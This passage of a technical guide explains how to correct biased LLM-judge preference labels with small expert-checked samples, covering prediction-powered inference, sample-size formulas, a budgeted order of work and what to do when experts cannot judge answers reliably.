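Experts who supply the trusted labels should not see the judge's choice before labeling. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes an experiment in which people who saw a system's assessment before giving their own usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong.

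### Correcting many machine labels with a small trusted sample

If experts label a random sample of the pairs, a team can measure the judge's average error and subtract it:

corrected estimate = judge's mean on the large set + mean of (trusted label − judge's label) on the small set

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is right on average for samples of any size.

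Suppose a judge favours the longer answer in 62% of 100,000 pairs. The team draws 800 pairs at random for experts to check. On those pairs, the judge favours the longer answer 61% of the time and the experts 53% of the time. The corrected estimate for all 100,000 pairs is 62 + (53 − 61) = 54%.

To find its standard error, the team also needs the variance of the difference between the two labels. If that is 0.25, which means that the judge and the experts disagree on about a quarter of the pairs,

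standard error = √(0.25/800 + 0.24/100,000) = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 50.5% to 57.5%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 800 checked pairs, so labelling another million pairs with the judge would barely narrow it. The uncorrected 62% has a standard error of only 0.15 points, so it looks much more precise even though it is eight points too high.

The correction is needed even when a judge's agreement is high. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can still be biased by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated statistical tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time. In one case with yes-or-no labels, uncorrected judge labels produced false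 alarms about 37% of the time, even though the judge's kappa with people was 0.81.

In the example, the corrected estimate is unbiased but no more precise than the 800 expert labels alone, which would give 53% with the same standard error of 1.8 points. Giving the judge less weight improves precision. Dorner and colleagues derive the best weight, which is about one half here and gives an estimate of 53.5% with a standard error of 1.5 points. That is as precise as about 1,050 expert labels alone. If the judge and experts disagreed on only 12% of the pairs, the estimate would be as precise as about 1,900 expert labels alone.

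The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts':

effective number of expert labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

where n is the number of pairs the experts check and N is the total. Arawjo recommends using a judge if ρ² is at least 0.4 and abandoning it below 0.2. The judge in the example has a ρ² of 0.24, so it is barely worth using. Dorner and colleagues also prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can do better than doubling the number of expert labels.

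The correction requires the checked pairs to be a random sample. Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at these pairs, because the judge would then make fewer errors on them than on the rest, and the correction would be too small. Teams should tune the judge on other pairs.

Experts' labels must also be more trustworthy than the labels they correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates LLM judges' error rates on Chatbot Arena by treating visitors' votes as the truth. This is reasonable for predicting votes, but it can't correct for voters' dislike of refusals. The paper's formula works for any cheap label, so a team could also use it to compare ordinary annotators with experts.

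### Using the correction in training

The corrected 54% is an average and doesn't show which of the 100,000 labels are wrong. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

corrected loss = average loss on all the machine labels − average on the trusted pairs of (loss with the machine label − loss with the trusted label)

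They use this in direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. The trusted pairs may come from an older dataset with responses from a different model. They then weight each trusted pair based on how much more or less likely its responses are under the model that wrote the machine-labelled responses than under the model that wrote the trusted ones.

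To test the method, the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in several datasets and restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. In one task, a small model learnt to write positive film reviews, and a classifier compared its reviews with those of the starting model.

| Training labels | Reviews more positive than the starting model's |
|---|---|
| Mixed labels, no correction | 83.9% |
| Mixed labels, with the correction | 93.3% |
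| All labels correct | 96.1% |

The improvement is large, but the experiment flipped labels at random, so it does not test systematic error, which the theory also covers. The correction used far more trusted labels than an audit needs. A fifth of 100,000 pairs is 20,000, while estimating one average takes 800. The theory suggests fewer would be enough if the judge were wrong less often.

### How many pairs to check

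Suppose a team wants to know whether experts prefer longer answers at all. If their true preference is 55%, the team wants an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784 pairs

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. A smaller effect needs many more pairs, because halving the difference quadruples the number. Kim's formula shows how much a judge reduces the number of expert labels if it has labelled 100,000 pairs:

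| Judge's ρ² with experts | Labels needed to tell 55% from 50% | Labels needed to tell 52% from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 784 | 4,900 |
| 0.4 | 472 | 3,000 |
| 0.8 | 158 | 1,020 |

A pair counts towards these totals only if its two answers differ in the feature. If only one answer has a list in a third of all pairs, a random sample of 800 pairs contains about 267 that count. That is enough to detect a preference of about 59% but not 55%. The team can include more of these pairs, as long as it records each pair's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

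Experts can also check more items where the judge is least reliable. In one of Kim's examples, the judge has a ρ² of 0.8 on half the items and 0.3 on the rest. Checking 33 items from the first half and 61 from the second gives the same precision as checking about 101 drawn evenly from both. The saving is small, and it is at most 13% in Kim's other examples.

### An order of work for a fixed budget

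A team with a fixed budget can start with cheap checks of all the data and use the results to decide where to spend more:

1. Write down the target and have two experts label the same 50 pairs separately. If they often disagree, rewrite the instructions before buying anything else.
2. Screen all the labels for features that predict choices, and run a judge on every pair. List the features that win more often than they seem to deserve.
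3. Test the suspects with counterfactual pairs, using new annotators and the original instructions.
4. Check a random sample of the original pairs against experts, correct answers or later outcomes.
5. Select answers with the trained reward model and have experts check the winners.

An analyst with $20,000 and 100,000 pairs might pay experts $10 a label and annotators 50 cents. Those two prices are invented, but the judge's price is the one from 2023.

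| Step | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 50 pairs, two experts | $1,000 |
| Judge on all the data | 100,000 pairs | $4,000 |
| Experiments | 3 features, 200 edited pairs each, three annotators | $900 |
| Random sample | 800 pairs, one expert | $8,000 |
| Winners of selection | 600 pairs, one expert | $6,000 |
| Total | | $19,900 |

The 200 edited pairs for each feature are enough to detect a preference of about 60% or more. This step could miss weaker effects, but a team that can run only three experiments should look for large effects first.

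The team should draw the random sample from the whole dataset, including pairs that raised no suspicion, because no other step before selection can reveal a problem nobody thought to look for. But the sample is poor at finding rare problems, because a fault in 1% of the pairs will appear only about eight times in a sample of 800. If even a few such faults could cause serious harm, the team should search for them separately.

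Because some outcomes take months to arrive, a team that wants hindsight ratings should depart from this order and ask users at the start for permission to follow up, while it runs the easier checks.

### When to stop, relabel or change the label

The team should decide in advance how large an error it will tolerate. In the length example, the judge favoured longer answers eight points more often than the experts, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 11.5 points. With a limit of three points, the team would have to act, but with a limit of ten, the result would be inconclusive and the team would need more expert labels.

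A team can stop checking when the whole interval for each suspected error falls within the limit and experts' ratings rise with the reward in the selection test. It should stop training if the reward keeps rising while experts' ratings fall.

Relabelling makes sense when labellers were asked the right question but some of their answers were wrong. The errors may be concentrated in a recognisable group of pairs, such as technical questions labelled by people without the relevant knowledge. Before paying to relabel the whole group, the team should relabel a small part of it and check that the new labels agree better with the experts than the old ones did.

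If careful annotators follow clear instructions and still prefer the wrong answer, the team needs a different label. For example, asking more shoppers whether they liked a chatbot's advice won't reveal whether the recommended television has the right features. The team could ask the shoppers again after the television is delivered, or check its specifications.

Removing a suspicious feature from the labels can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which two ways of reducing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators preferred longer answers. In the example, experts chose the longer answer slightly more than half the time, so the aim should be to reduce the judge's preference for longer answers to match theirs rather than eliminate it.

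### When experts cannot judge the answers

This order of work fails if the experts can't tell which answer is better, because the corrected estimate then includes their own error, no matter how many pairs they check.

A weak reference can even reverse a ranking, as Dorner and colleagues prove for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the reference is a judge that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets five more right and B gets ten more. Model A matches the judge on 95 questions, including 15 that both get wrong, and model B matches it on only 90. The better model scores lower because it avoids more of the judge's mistakes. The same could happen with human experts as the reference if a model correctly answered every question they did and more.

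A team can measure how reliable its experts are by planting known errors in some answers. Suppose experts catch 60% of the planted errors and wrongly report errors in 5% of sound answers. If they report errors in 20% of the ordinary answers, the correction from the study of medical costs gives

(0.20 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.40) = 27%

as the true share with errors. This is probably too low, because planted errors are likely to be easier to spot than those that a model has learnt to make convincing.

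People or programs can check some answers part by part. A team can run code against hidden tests, and a researcher can look up each source that a medical summary cites. If no such check exists and the outcome will take years to appear, a team can still use the labels to learn which answers people prefer. But it can't tell when further training starts to make the answers worse, so it has good reason to limit how far it optimises for the labels.
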